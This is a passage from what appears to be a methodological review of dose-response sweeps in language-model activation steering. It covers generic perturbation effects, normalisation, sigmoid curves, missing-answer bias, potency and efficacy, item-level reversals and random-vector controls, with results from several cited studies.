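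*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) derives the general form of this effect while approximating how often steering switches on a feature. Features are the components into which a separate network decomposes the activations. For a feature that is on with probability σ, the α² term is proportional to σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), which is positive when σ is below 0.5, negative when it is above 0.5, and zero at 0.5. The baseline in the formality example was 0.50, so if the score were a probability, this kind of curvature could not explain the 0.04. Researchers can check other cases by repeating the split on log-odds.

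### How damage can push a readout one way

Disturbing a model in any direction tends to make it worse at predicting text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Such a model already has the lowest error it can reach, so the slope of the error at α = 0 is zero and moving in either direction raises it. Near zero, cross-entropy, the standard measure of prediction error, therefore grows in proportion to α². They also found the predicted U-shape around α = 0 in real models, using a million tokens of web text.

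Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured a similar effect while holding the amount of the concept constant. They first steered each activation to a chosen angle with the concept direction. Then they rotated the rest of the activation slightly toward or away from some other direction, keeping the activation's length and its angle with the concept direction fixed. Perplexity, which rises as prediction gets worse, was 1.05 times its starting value at −0.1 radians and 1.06 times at +0.1. It was 1.22 times at −0.2 and 1.23 times at +0.2.

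The sign-symmetric part of those figures is 0.055 at the smaller angle and 0.225 at the larger, while the odd part is only 0.005 at both. Doubling the angle made the symmetric part about four times as large, as an α² term would. Random directions showed much the same pattern, though there were only two cases.

Each half of a U-shaped curve is monotonic. If a researcher tries to steer a model toward lying, uses only positive doses and counts wrong answers, general damage to the model could make errors rise steadily even if the vector had nothing to do with lying.

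Damage can also make unlikely answers more likely by shrinking the differences between the model's token scores, which flattens the output distribution. If "yes" has a 10 per cent probability against "no", halving its log-odds raises that to 25 per cent, and cutting them to a quarter raises it to 37 per cent. The probability approaches 50 per cent as the log-odds shrink towards zero. If "yes" is the answer that indicates the concept, the resulting curve looks like successful steering.

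This problem has arisen in experiments on introspection, where researchers add a concept vector and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared that question with others, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the injection pushed the model toward "yes" almost equally for both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999. Greater strength increased this push but added no effect specific to introspection. *Introspection or confusion?*, an online post, describes the same pattern in Mistral 22B and some much smaller models.

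Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) considers lowered confidence as an explanation for its results in Claude Opus 4.1, but reports that the same vectors did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), random vectors of matching length raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

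The Opus control is less conclusive than it looks, because a count of "yes" answers can miss a shift in the underlying scores. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.30 to 0.76, but it raises 0.001 only to 0.007, a change few people would notice in a sample of answers. The comparison in *Latent Introspection* doesn't have this problem, because it tested both kinds of vector on the same question. Generic disturbance is evidently enough to produce a dose-dependent "yes" in some models and settings, but not in others.

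Sometimes the judge distorts the curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B toward "evil" and asked a larger model whether the concept was present in each text. Their instructions allowed it to count any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence. At fairly low doses, the steered model produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. The curve rose early, dipped and then rose again. Stricter instructions, with examples of sadness and gibberish that should not count, removed most of the early rise.

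### Angle and length

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation, and the length can matter on its own. Before computing token scores, a transformer normalises the final activation, which roughly means dividing it by its length. Suppose a researcher adds a vector at right angles to that activation, in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the token scores. The vector still makes the activation longer, so normalisation shrinks the rest of the activation.

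Some neurons do this in ordinary use. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes one that greatly increases the length when researchers activate it. The token ranking hardly changes, but the distribution becomes flatter. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that such neurons write almost exclusively to directions that have very little effect on the token scores. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), removing components in this region also changed how flat the output distribution was, though removing some of them made almost no difference.

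At relative dose d, adding a vector at right angles multiplies the length by √(1 + d²), and normalisation divides the original scores by the same amount. By a rough calculation, our 10 per cent "yes" becomes 10.4 per cent at a relative dose of 0.2, 17 per cent at 1 and 27 per cent at 2. Subtracting the vector gives the same result. The effect is therefore negligible at small doses, but at large ones it could produce a sizeable dose-response curve.

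Aparin and Gaintseva tested how much the length of an activation matters by training simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations, across seven models and four datasets. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifier was right 92.5 per cent of the time with the full activation, 92.4 per cent with every activation scaled to the same length and 53.4 per cent with the length alone. The other models and datasets gave similar results, with length alone always close to chance.

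They also set the cosine between the activation and the concept direction to a fixed value and varied only the activation's length. The next table compares activations at their original length with activations 1.2 times as long. Perplexity is shown as a multiple of its unsteered value, and task gain is the improvement on the target measure in percentage points.

| Cosine with the concept | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 1.2 times the length | Task gain, original length | Task gain, 1.2 times the length |
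|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

At the strongest setting, the extra length cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 but changed the task gain by less than 1.5 points. Over the full range of lengths tested, the task gain changed by at most about 2.5 points. Extra length is therefore a poor explanation of why steering moved the target measure on these four datasets. Separately, Aparin and Gaintseva added the vector in the usual way and then restored the activation's original length, which also made little difference.

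These results do not rule out the flattening mechanism for other readouts. The researchers steered three-quarters of the way through each model, and stretching the whole activation is different from adding a vector at right angles to it. Normalisation removes the stretch from the next layer's input, but the stretched activation still makes up a larger share of the running sum as later layers add to it. The large changes in perplexity also suggest that activation length could strongly affect any readout that depends on fluency.

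### When a concept follows an S-curve and its words do not

The first-order argument covers only small doses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the whole curve under strong assumptions. In their simplified setting, every token belongs to exactly one concept, and every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after contexts that share its concept and a lower one after all others. The model has learned these probabilities exactly. It stores one vector per context and turns that vector into token scores with a single matrix, with no later layers or normalisation. The steering vector is a difference of means.

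Under these assumptions, steering reweights the probability p(z) of each token z:

p_α(z) = p(z) × exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) × exp(αM(z′))

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the positive contexts minus its average in the negative ones. M(z) is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

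The slope of a token's curve is p_α(z) times the amount by which M(z) exceeds the average M, where the average weights each token by its current probability. As α rises, tokens with a high M gain probability and pull the average up. A token therefore becomes more likely until the average exceeds its M, then becomes less likely. Only tokens with the highest M become more likely over the whole range of α, and only those with the lowest M become less likely over the whole range.

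The total probability of the target concept's tokens, F, behaves more simply. Its slope is F(1 − F) times the gap between the average M inside the concept and the average M outside it. That gap is always positive, so F always rises. F rises slowly when it is near 0 or 1 and faster in between, which gives an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve.

An invented example shows both results. The target concept is joy, represented by two words. "Glad" starts at a probability of 0.10 and has M = 1, and "ecstatic" starts at 0.01 and has M = 3. Everything else has M = 0.

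| α | "glad" | "ecstatic" | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The vector promotes joy at every step, but the probability of "glad" doubles and then falls almost to zero because "ecstatic" takes up most of the probability. Whether the researcher reports a monotonic response depends on which column they use as the readout.

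The reweighting formula does not need v to represent anything. For an arbitrary vector in the same model, M(z) is simply the amount by which one unit of the vector raises the score of token z. Most tokens again rise and then fall, and any group of tokens that all gain more than every token outside it follows a rising S-curve. For two tokens A and B,

log[p_α(A)/p_α(B)] = log[p(A)/p(B)] + α[M(A) − M(B)]

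which is a perfectly straight line. A log-probability difference between two words is therefore monotonic at every dose for every vector that treats the two words differently. Building the vector from examples of joy ensures that the joy words are the ones that gain, but it is not what makes the curve smooth or S-shaped.

Real transformers only partly follow these predictions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models, from 9 million to 8 billion parameters, on twelve concepts. They consistently saw the predicted rise and fall of individual tokens. The S-curve for whole concepts held "more often" than not. It was less clean for difficult concepts such as lying than for joy, and erratic when they steered early layers. They also prove that normalisation makes a real transformer's output independent of the prompt at very large doses, because the added vector outweighs everything else.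 The curve must level off at those doses, but it may peak and fall first, as measured curves sometimes do.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reach the S-curve by another route. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, and assume that steering changes the log-odds of that belief in proportion to the dose:

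log-odds = b + aα + e(N)

Here b is the starting belief, a is the strength of the vector and e(N) is the evidence from N examples in the prompt. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-curve when converted to probability. After fitting, the formula predicted held-out behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas.

This test could hardly have failed to show a monotonic curve, because Bigelow and colleagues found that very large doses break the pattern and confined their main analysis to the range in which belief changes monotonically. Their formula also makes a more demanding prediction of how many examples the prompt needs at each dose before the model adopts the persona. The predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.97, which supports the claim that doses and examples add together in log-odds. It is weaker support for the claim that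 the vector represents the persona, because any vector that shifted the log-odds linearly would fit the same formula with its own value of a.

Whether a curve is monotonic therefore does not establish whether the vector is a concept direction. A researcher who tracked only "glad" would see a non-monotonic curve and wrongly reject a vector that promotes joy at every dose. Another who tracked "glad" against "table" could draw a vector at random, keep it if the first reading went up, and get a rising straight line across all doses in the simplified model.

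## Sweeps of a single direction: what the measured curves show

Psychologists can make people feel more grateful by asking them to write about a time when someone helped them. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, tested whether adding a vector could replace this writing task when a language model answers as a simulated person. Fan measured several outcomes at every dose, so the study is a good example of what a sweep of one direction can establish.

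Fan gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the profiles of 100 survey participants and had it fill in questionnaires as each of them. In some runs the model did a writing task first, and in others Fan replaced the task by adding a direction at three neighbouring layers. The gratitude direction was the average activation for people's accounts of feeling grateful minus the average for their descriptions of a morning routine. A separate direction contrasted incidents in which the writers had no control with incidents in which they had control.

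Fan scaled each direction to length 1, so the coefficient is the length of the vector added at each layer. The table gives the average scores on a 1-to-7 scale and the percentage of personas with usable answers. The lower half shows results for the lack-of-control direction, which should reduce the sense of control at positive doses.

| Coefficient | −2.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
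| Gratitude (target) | 3.75 | 3.85 | 3.97 | 4.55 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Feeling moved and uplifted | 3.62 | 3.51 | 3.73 | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.01 |
| Concern for people hurt by tariffs | 5.89 | 6.07 | 6.33 | 6.25 | 6.61 | 6.56 |
| Usable answers (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 72 |
| Sense of control (target) | 4.79 | 4.25 | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.39 |
| Mental fatigue | 2.55 | 2.65 | 3.59 | 3.73 | 4.06 | 4.49 |
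| Desire for predictability | 4.73 | 5.29 | 5.28 | 5.22 | 5.20 | 4.75 |
| Usable answers (%) | 99 | 97 | 97 | 93 | 91 | 77 |

Both target scores responded monotonically. Fan also reports a standardised effect size, the average change within a persona divided by the standard deviation of those changes. Compared with no steering, the effect sizes for gratitude were 0.13, 0.58, 1.24 and 1.71 at the four positive doses, although the smallest could easily be chance. For the sense of control, they were 0.98, 1.01, 0.72 and 0.92 in the intended direction, which is not monotonic. The average change grew at every step, from 1.16 points to 2.05, but the personas' individual changes also became more spread out. Their implied standard deviation rose from about 1.2 points to 2.2.

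The other measures make it doubtful that the gratitude vector affects gratitude in particular. When the model did the writing task, gratitude rose by 1.10 points and the feeling of being moved and uplifted by 0.58. At the highest dose of the vector, they rose by 2.24 and 2.35. The vector may increase pleasant emotion in general, or it may make the model choose higher numbers, since a higher number meant more of the emotion on every questionnaire item. A preference for high numbers cannot explain the results for control, where one score fell while another rose, but a generally gloomier mood could.

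The fatigue score comes from questions about how hard it was to recall and describe an event, but the model had done neither in the steered runs. The score still rose at every dose, so a readout can respond monotonically even when the questions make little sense.

The desire for predictability also fell at every positive dose, though only the drop at 3.9 was statistically reliable. Pushing toward being in control, at −2.5, lowered the score just as much, so the curve peaks near zero. Without that result, one might conclude that feeling powerless makes the simulated people care less about predictability. The writing task had no reliable effect on this measure.

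Fan used only one negative dose. Adding the gratitude vector at 2.5 raised gratitude by 0.70 points, while subtracting it lowered gratitude by only 0.10. The odd part of the response is 0.40 and the sign-symmetric part is 0.30. The asymmetry may be because a morning routine is not the opposite of gratitude, so there is no clear reason for subtracting the vector to reduce gratitude. The control direction had a real opposite, and subtracting it raised the sense of control by 0.53 points.

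### When only the usable answers count

Fan used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to extract the numbers from each answer. If it could not find them all, Fan regenerated the answer, once for gratitude and up to twice for control. If every attempt failed, Fan left the persona out of the average. At the highest dose, this removed 28 personas from the gratitude results and 23 from the control results.

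Leaving out the missing answers is harmless only if they would have resembled the others. Setting the dose does not guarantee this, because the dose affects which answers are missing. *Estimating and reporting treatment effects in clinical trials for weight management* describes the same problem in trials of the weight-loss drug liraglutide. Patients on the drug typically stopped taking it because they could not tolerate it, while patients on the placebo typically stopped because it was not working. The patients who finished therefore differed between the two groups, even though patients had been assigned at random.

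Larger samples do not remove the bias from analysing only the animals that survive. *Rethinking animal attrition in preclinical research* reports a simulation in which the treatment had no effect on the measured volume, but its side effects influenced which animals survived. With mild side effects and 10 per cent of the animals lost, analysing only the survivors gave an average apparent effect of about −2 cubic millimetres. With severe side effects and half the animals lost, the apparent effect was about −25 cubic millimetres, whether the experiment had 10 animals or 50.

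Fan had one advantage over those experiments in that every persona appeared at every dose. The 72 personas with usable answers at the highest gratitude dose can therefore be compared with their own unsteered answers. Their unsteered average was 3.95, close to the 3.85 for all 100, so they were not unusually grateful to begin with. The comparison cannot show how the other 28 would have responded to the vector.

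If we assume that steering would have had no effect on the missing personas and assign each of them the unsteered average, gratitude falls from 5.66 to 5.53 between the last two doses, and its curve is no longer monotonic. The sense of control still falls at every dose, from 3.17 at the lowest to 2.82 at the highest. The last step of the gratitude curve therefore depends on the unknown scores, while the control curve is less sensitive to them.

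### Where the sweep stops

Fan chose the doses after a pilot with three personas. At a coefficient of 4.5, the first persona gave the maximum gratitude score of 7, the next answer was unusable, and Fan stopped the pilot. The main sweep ended at 3.9. This was sensible for someone who wants to use the vector, but it means the monotonic curve covers only a range in which Fan already had reason to expect usable answers and a rising score.

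Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested higher doses, steering Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, pirates and unusual punctuation, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Trait scores generally rose, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily, approaching zero at the largest coefficients.

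In that experiment, therefore, the damage rose steadily with the coefficient, while the trait followed an inverted U. (Bas and Novak treated refusals, and answers for which the judge gave no clear number, as missing, so selection may also have biased their curves.) For one behaviour, a sweep over the same range could produce either a peak or a steady rise, depending on how much data went into the vector. With few training examples the best coefficient was low, but with more examples the trait score kept growing as the coefficient increased.

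Wu and colleagues found the same shape with a very different readout, the difference in log-probability between words for concepts such as Paris and Tokyo. Over relative doses from 0 to 8, the effect peaked at low to intermediate doses, though the exact location of the peak varied by model. Some bend of this kind is unsurprising, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the vector outweighs the prompt at very large doses.

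A sweep that stops too early can also make a direction look unsteerable when it only needs stronger steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports the smallest coefficient at which each of 100 features in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model reached a set threshold for its effect on refusals. Twelve never reached it within the range tested, but refusal rates for such features still dropped substantially at a coefficient of −20.

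### A rising trend that came from the measuring

The dose scale causes more trouble when researchers compare models. Wu and colleagues began with a simple pipeline that many people might use by default. In five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they computed difference-of-means vectors, using neutral sentences as the negatives, and added them at one fixed layer with the same coefficient in every model. They then measured the probability of the target word's first token. The effect rose with each increase in model size, which could easily have been read as evidence that steerability emerges with scale.

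The same coefficient did not give the models the same dose, however, because the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the activation's. Those fractions did not rise steadily with model size, so they probably could not have produced the trend alone. Wu and colleagues attribute the trend to a combination of the raw units, the readout and the operating point (the layer and strength at which they steered).

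They corrected the units by scaling every vector to a chosen fraction of the activation's length. They corrected the readout by replacing the first-token probability with the difference between target words and control words, so that a general change in word probabilities would count for less. They corrected the operating point by choosing the best layer and strength on some of their 24 concepts and measuring the effect on the rest. With all three corrections, steering still worked in every model. The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.11 to +0.73, so there may be no trend.

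Wu and colleagues conclude that any one of the corrections is enough to remove the trend. Their evidence is most direct for the corrected readout, which they used with every combination of raw or scaled doses and fixed or selected operating points. None of the four combinations had a statistically significant trend. But raw doses at a fixed operating point still gave a slope of +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. This makes the trend uncertain but doesn't show that it was absent.

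Correcting the units but keeping the operating point fixed could make steering appear to fail in larger models. At one hand-picked layer, with a relative dose of 1, the share of concepts that passed Wu and colleagues' tests (which included a comparison with random directions) was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from the smallest model to the largest. With selected operating points, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The hand-picked layer was two-thirds of the way through each model, while the selection procedure always chose one about four-fifths of the way through.

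Relative dose is a better unit than the raw coefficient, but it measures only the length of the push. Wu and colleagues caution that two models may respond differently to pushes of the same length, so a gap between the models' curves doesn't necessarily mean that one represents the concept better.

### Potency and maximum effect

Pharmacologists compare whole curves by fitting a formula to them, most commonly the four-parameter logistic, according to *Robust dose-response curve estimation applied to high content screening data analysis*. For positive doses it can take the form

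R(α) = L + (U − L) / [1 + (m/α)^s]

where L is the response at very low doses, U is the response at very high doses, and s sets how steeply the curve climbs between them. The midpoint is m, because when α equals m the bracket equals 2 and the response is exactly halfway from L to U.

The midpoint measures potency, since a more potent drug needs a smaller dose to reach half its full effect. Efficacy is the largest effect the drug can produce, here U − L. *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice* points out that people often confuse the two, although the more potent of two drugs can have the lower maximum effect.

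An effect measured at one dose cannot show whether a curve's midpoint fell or its maximum rose. In a hypothetical example, a researcher steers a model in chat and then in agent tasks. The chat curve has L = 0, U = 0.50, m = 4 and s = 2. In the agent tasks, either the midpoint m halves to 2 or the maximum U rises to 0.80.

| Coefficient | Chat | Agent, midpoint 2 | Agent, maximum 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
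| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

At a coefficient of 4, both agent curves give 0.40, 1.6 times the chat effect, but their practical consequences differ. If the midpoint has halved, the researcher can restore the old effect by halving the coefficient. If the maximum has risen, a strong dose can produce effects in agent tasks that no dose could produce in chat.

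Pinto fitted such curves to how often models refused requests, steering some models toward refusal and others away from it. In the five cases analysed in most detail, the fitted plateaus in chat and agent tasks agreed to within 0.012, but most of the midpoints moved. The midpoint for Llama-3.1-8B was a dose of 5.9 in agent tasks and 4.8 in chat. For Qwen2.5-7B, steered toward refusal, it was 20.6 in agent tasks and 33.0 in chat. Yet the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect was 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen at a dose of 53. Anyone who tested only those doses would have concluded that the change of setting hardly mattered in either model.

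The matching plateaus do not prove equal efficacy, as Pinto notes. When steering removes refusals, the refusal rate plateaus at zero in both settings because it cannot go lower, however strong the vector's effect. Fan's gratitude score, at 6.19, was also approaching its limit of 7.

A fitted midpoint can also be an artefact. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B toward refusal in agent tasks, the measured effect reached 0.995 at a dose of 30 but fell to about zero at 43 because the text had become incoherent. The fitting program placed the midpoint at 37, beyond the collapse, which implied that agent tasks needed about 20 units more than chat. The doses at which the measured curves crossed the halfway level implied that agent tasks needed 3.6 units less. Pinto excluded this case and would fit a curve only to sweeps with at least five doses, spanning at least a fourfold range that included the midpoint.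 Only one of 25 earlier sweeps in both settings met that standard.

Potency and efficacy help predict what a dose will do in another setting, but they are weak evidence about what the vector represents. A low midpoint may mean only that the vector aligns well with the readout.

### Items that move the other way

Every curve so far is an average over prompts or personas, and an average can rise while many of the individual curves fall. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a behaviour such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The readout was the model's score for the answer that showed the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. Braun fitted a straight line to each set's average readout at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to +1.5.

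Adding the vector raised the average readout across the datasets, but lowered the readout on about a third of the individual questions. That proportion ranged from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets, and was 9.5 to 22.5 per cent even in the six that responded best. Random sampling cannot explain these reversals, because Braun took the readout directly from the model's token scores.

Such reversals could mean that the vector contains something besides the concept. Suppose that a vector raises the readout by 1 per unit of α through the concept, but also makes the model favour the letter A. The preference for A adds 2 on questions where A is the answer that shows the behaviour, and subtracts 2 where that answer is B. With equal numbers of both kinds, and all readouts starting at zero, the results are:

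| Answer that shows the behaviour | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| B | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −1 | 0 | +1 |

A pure concept vector that raised every question by 1 would give the same bottom row. Balancing the letters removes the preference for A from the average, but the model still has that preference and does the opposite of what the researcher wants on half the questions. The researcher can see the problem in the slopes of individual questions and find the cause by sorting those slopes by letter.

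Tan and colleagues, whom Braun cites, traced part of steering's unreliability to models' preferences for particular answer tokens. Braun's own experiments suggest another cause, since reversals were less common in datasets where the training pairs gave activation differences pointing in similar directions. Where the directions varied more, the average vector was a poor match for many of the pairs, so perhaps no single direction captures those behaviours well.

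Raising the dose is a poor remedy for prompts that resist steering. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted at ordinary strengths. A coefficient of 8 moved the score difference on almost all of them, but the completions were often incoherent or off topic.

Fan's results probably contain reversals as well. If the personas' changes were roughly normally distributed, the effect size of 0.72 at the third dose would mean that about 24 per cent of them reported more control when the vector should have reduced it. Some of these reversals may be noise, because Fan generated the answers with random sampling.

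### What to report from a sweep

Researchers should fix the doses before they see the main results, using separate prompts to find a suitable range. Fan kept the three pilot personas in the main sample, a small flaw that is easy to avoid. Pinto's minimum of five doses over a fourfold range is a reasonable starting point. The range should also extend past the dose at which the text starts to deteriorate, to show whether the target score changes direction before text quality declines. Negative doses should match the positive ones in size. With a single negative dose, as in Fan's study, researchers can split the response into its odd and sign-symmetric parts only at that size.

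Researchers need to report each dose as a fraction of the activation's length at the layer where they add the vector. If they add vectors at several layers, the additions accumulate. Three vectors of length 3.9 pointing the same way add up to 11.7 by the last layer, unless the model's own processing cancels some of it.

Along with the average curve, the researcher can fit a line to each prompt's readout over the range where the average is still rising, and publish the slopes or at least the proportion that are negative. If the answers are randomly sampled, the researcher also needs repeated unsteered runs to show how many negative slopes would occur by chance.

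The plot of the target score should also show output quality and the number of unusable answers at each dose. Researchers can also report the lowest and highest averages possible given the missing answers. At Fan's highest gratitude dose, these limits are 4.7 and 6.4, compared with 5.6 and 5.8 at the previous dose, so it is unclear whether the average over all 100 personas was still rising.

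## Sweeps of random and orthogonal directions

The simplest way to check for a generic perturbation effect is to repeat the sweep with a random vector and compare the two curves.

### Running the same sweep with a random vector

To pick a direction at random in a space of d dimensions, a researcher draws d numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and uses them as the vector's entries, which makes every direction equally likely. The random vector r then needs the same length as the concept direction v:

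r′ = r × ‖v‖ / ‖r‖

Everything else stays the same, including the layer, the token positions, the coefficients and the prompts. If the model samples its answers, the researcher also reuses the random seeds. Each sweep gives a slope or, more simply, a swing, which is the difference between the readings at the two ends of the dose range.

Reusing the prompts also allows an item-by-item comparison. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tests a direction that makes a model follow the text in its prompt. On 137 questions, the share of answers that followed the text rose from 0.467 without steering to 0.584 at α = 30, while with random vectors of matching strength it stayed flat at 0.453. At α = 25, the direction improved 11.7 per cent of the items and worsened 1.5 per cent. Random vectors improved 1.5 per cent and worsened 2.9 per cent, so they did change some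 answers, but the changes nearly cancelled in the average.

### The correctness direction and its controls

Cho and colleagues ran this comparison for their correctness direction. They trained their classifier on 200 TruthfulQA questions and steered Qwen2-7B on the other 617, adding the vector at layer 20 of 28. They scaled the vector to 5 per cent of the average activation length, so α = 5 should correspond to a relative dose of 0.25. The error rate fell from 0.61 to 0.52 in this sweep.

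They repeated the sweep with a random vector and an orthogonal one, and then on five more models. The table gives each swing in percentage points, as the error rate at α = −5 minus the error rate at α = +5. A positive swing means errors fell as α rose.

| Model | Correctness direction | Random | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | +9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
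| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The correctness direction reduced errors in all six models. This is evidence in itself, because Cho and colleagues had fixed the direction's sign from the training labels. If each sign were equally likely to reduce or increase errors, all six would reduce them one time in 64.

In Qwen2-7B, the correctness direction produced a statistically significant swing (p < 0.001), but the random vector did not (p = 0.81). The random vector may still have had an effect. If we treat the two ends of the sweep as separate samples of 617 questions, each swing has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the 95 per cent interval for the random vector runs from about −6 to +5. The two swings differ by 9.9 points, with an interval from about 2 to 18, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain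 the difference.

These tests treat the questions as a sample, but a claim about random directions in general also needs a sample of directions. Cho and colleagues define a single random vector and don't report how many they drew, so the comparison seems to rest on one random direction per model. Their orthogonal control hardly adds a second direction, because it is the same random vector minus its component along the correctness direction, and in 3,584 dimensions the two typically differ by about one degree. The swings from these two vectors still differ by up to 1.4 points, which gives a rough idea of how much the error rate can move after such a small change to the vector.

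Cho and colleagues subtract the orthogonal vector's swing from the correctness direction's and call the difference specificity. For Gemma-2-2B, this gives 2.8 − (−4.5) = 7.3 points, among the higher values in the set. But the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. Reversing the vector would have swapped the ends of its sweep, changing −4.5 to +4.5 and the specificity to −1.7. Comparing the sizes of the swings without their signs avoids this problem. The correctness direction's swing is then larger than both controls' in five models and smaller than both in Gemma-2-2B.

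For Qwen2-7B, the experiment supports the claim that the output responds more to this direction than to a random vector of the same length. It does not help determine whether the direction encodes correctness or something else, such as caution, because a random vector is unlikely to encode much of either.

### When the random direction moves the readout too

A random direction does not always produce a flat curve. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories. They had trained a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the next event would be social, meaning a change in relationships, status or alliances. They turned the classifier's weights into a direction and added it throughout the writing. Another model then listed and labelled each story's events without being told how the story had been steered. They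 measured the average share of a story's events that were social.

At each of six strengths, Jung and colleagues generated 100 stories with the direction added, 100 with it subtracted, 100 with a fixed random vector of the same length added, and 100 without steering. They measured strength in multiples of the natural spread of activations along the direction. The table shows the change from no steering in percentage points. For the four lower strengths, the random row is the difference between two of their published comparisons.

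| Strength | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction added | +2.4 | +1.6 | +5.9 | +3.6 | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Direction subtracted | +1.1 | −2.4 | −5.6 | −13.7 | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random vector added | +1.6 | −1.9 | −2.8 | −3.1 | −6.6 | −7.8 |

The random vector gave a monotonic curve, but the direction trained on social events did not when Jung and colleagues added it. Most of the random vector's small steps are within the noise, but its effects at the two highest strengths are probably real (p = 0.007 and 0.004). A reader who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the random vector suppresses social events.

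At the highest strength, adding the trained direction gave a score 33.9 points above the random vector's, and subtracting it gave a score 24.9 points below. The direction clearly does something this random vector does not. Whether adding or subtracting it has the larger effect depends on the baseline. Subtracting does when compared with no steering, but adding does when compared with the random vector.

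The better baseline depends on why the random vector lowered the score. If any large disturbance makes the model write fewer social events, the random curve is the right baseline for both signs. But the effect may be specific to this vector's direction, in which case subtracting the vector would have raised the score. Jung and colleagues tested only one random vector with one sign, which they describe as a limited control, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

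The trained direction's sign-symmetric part was −3.6 points at strength 16 and −3.3 at strength 32, which suggests some generic loss of social events, though less than the random vector's full effect. At strength 32, subtracting the direction had already reduced the share to 8 per cent, leaving little room for a further fall, and this may have distorted the symmetric part.

With many random vectors, a researcher can separate the two explanations. The average of the random curves estimates the generic effect at each dose, because the individual slopes are as often positive as negative and tend to cancel. The net effect of the concept direction is then

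net effect(α) = R_v(α) − average of R_r(α) over the random vectors

where R_v and R_r are the readouts under the two kinds of vector. The spread of the random curves shows how large an effect can arise from an arbitrary direction.

In other experiments the correction is close to zero. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, steered Gemma-2-9B toward explaining things by analogy. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for use of analogy, fluency and relevance, and Xu combined the three scores. The analogy vector raised the combined score from 3.22 to 3.94 at α = 1. Random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22 as α varied from 0 to 2, although Xu does not state how many there were.

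Xu found a flat curve for the same control, but Jung and colleagues found that it moved the score by nearly 8 points, so researchers can't assume it will have no effect. They need to measure a concept direction's effect against the random curve for the same model, readout and doses, not against zero.

### What random vectors leave untested

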